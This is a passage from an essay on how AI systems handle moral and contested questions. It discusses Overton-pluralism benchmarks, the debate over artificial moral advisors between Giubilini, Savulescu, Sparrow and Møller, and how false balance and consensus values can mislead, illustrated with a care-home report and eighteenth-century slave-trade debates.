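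The last of these suits research on many answers but would mislead somebody who asks once and sees one view with no sign of the others. A reader of the care-home report needs the full range of views and the number of people who hold each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even a single small model can learn to give several perspectives.

Researchers have begun to test how well models do this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used benchmarks, OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA, that compare a model's answers with opinion surveys. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans how well answers from eight models represented their own views. The score is the share of distinct viewpoints whose holders felt represented,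 so an answer that satisfies two groups out of five gets 0.4. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The night carers applied a similar test, and these results show that models can fail it.

*MoReBench* (2025) evaluates a model's moral reasoning more than its verdict. In one case, an AI chess tutor must decide whether to give fewer hints because its best students have come to depend on them, while students in evening classes have little access to the tutor. A model could reach a sensible decision without considering the evening students, and a benchmark that scored only the decision would not detect the omission.

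All these methods require someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues' definition relies on the Overton window, but in Liverpool in 1780, supporting the slave trade was widely acceptable and supporting immediate emancipation was much less so.

### The dispute over moral advisers

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, also propose steering a model towards the user's own perspective. They imagine software that learns a person's principles and applies them using more information than the person could gather. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." People who could not state their principles would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would infer rules from their answers.

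The advice would sometimes seem wrong, and Giubilini and Savulescu count that as an advantage. If the adviser told a utilitarian to give away most of her income, she might decide to give away a third instead, or conclude that she was not a utilitarian after all. Either way, she would learn something about her own views.

One objection is that the software would apply a cruel person's principles as faithfully as anyone else's. Giubilini and Savulescu would add "moral filters", chosen with the help of experts, to stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal, for example. These filters would prevent the worst uses, but they would protect people only from wrongs the experts already recognise. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that such an adviser risks becoming an echo chamber for the user's moral views.

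In *Why machines cannot be moral*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) rejects the idea of relying on machines for moral advice. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment his father would probably live another ten years in poorer health, and without it his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, although it would be sensible to let an app calculate the interest on a mortgage. Someone else can do a calculation for Adam, but if he comes to regret the decision, the remorse will be his. Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life of the person who gives it, which listeners judge partly by face and voice. A machine has no such life, so it can at most advise people the way a book does.

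The ethicist Nikolaj Møller replied in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022) that readers often judge an author wise from the text alone. He also describes a shy man with a stutter who has no moral authority in his community, but whose family rightly follow his advice because his judgment is excellent. In Møller's view, the test of an adviser is whether they judge better than the person asking, and the signs of that are relevant experience and freedom from bias.

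Møller is right about faces and voices. Being no better than a book is also a mild criticism, given what *American Slavery As It Is* achieved. But he doesn't explain in his reply how Adam could find out whether the app's judgment is better than Adam's own. Testers can check an app's arithmetic against known answers, but they have no such answers for the hardest moral choices. Møller himself wrote that he knew of no app with the credentials he described.

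Sparrow accepts that facts and ethical theories are equally useful no matter who supplies them. Adam could properly ask how well his father would recover and how many lives the organs would save. An instrument that supplies evidence and states which principle each conclusion depends on therefore avoids most of Sparrow's objection. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai worry that people who rely on machines for moral advice will lose the skill of judging for themselves, and they prefer advisers that inspire people over advisers that tell them what to do. That could protect the skill, but a machine can also inspire people to do wrong, so an inspiring machine would need the symmetry test as much as one that gives arguments.

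### When balance misleads

Presenting several views can hide that one is much better supported. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes explained it entirely, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first. An even-handed summary of the Privy Council's hearings on the slave trade would likewise have set Norris's story of rescued captives beside the surgeons' evidence, even after Devaynes had contradicted Norris.

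A better report would state how strong the evidence is for each factual claim, regardless of how many people believe it. If a care home owner defends sedating residents by saying the home was never short of staff, but the rotas show one carer on duty for thirty residents, the report should print that staffing figure next to his argument. When one side's factual claims keep failing, the other side's moral conclusion gains support, which is a large part of why the case against slavery became so strong. Checking facts does not settle disputes in which both sides accept them. Some members of Parliament, for example, hardly denied the cruelty of slavery but worried that abolition would ruin Liverpool.

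An operator might want the system to announce the right answer in those disputes too. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses using AI as a "moral microscope" to detect objective facts about right and wrong, and relays a warning from the philosophers Klincewicz and Frank that without a reliable way to know such facts, the AI may mistake bias for them. *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) describes a dilemma for engineers who build values into a machine. If they use today's consensus, they may help to entrench it, since moral progress usually begins with a minority, but if they choose more progressive values, they impose their own outlook on people who never agreed to it.

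Publishing percentages has a milder version of the first fault, since readers may side with the majority just because it is the majority. The care-home report should therefore give each group's reasons, and the evidence for and against them, before the numbers. Once inspectors have confirmed that certain homes drugged residents because they were short of staff, the report can say so without a balancing paragraph. It can then set out what relatives and night carers each think a home should do when only one carer turns up for a shift.
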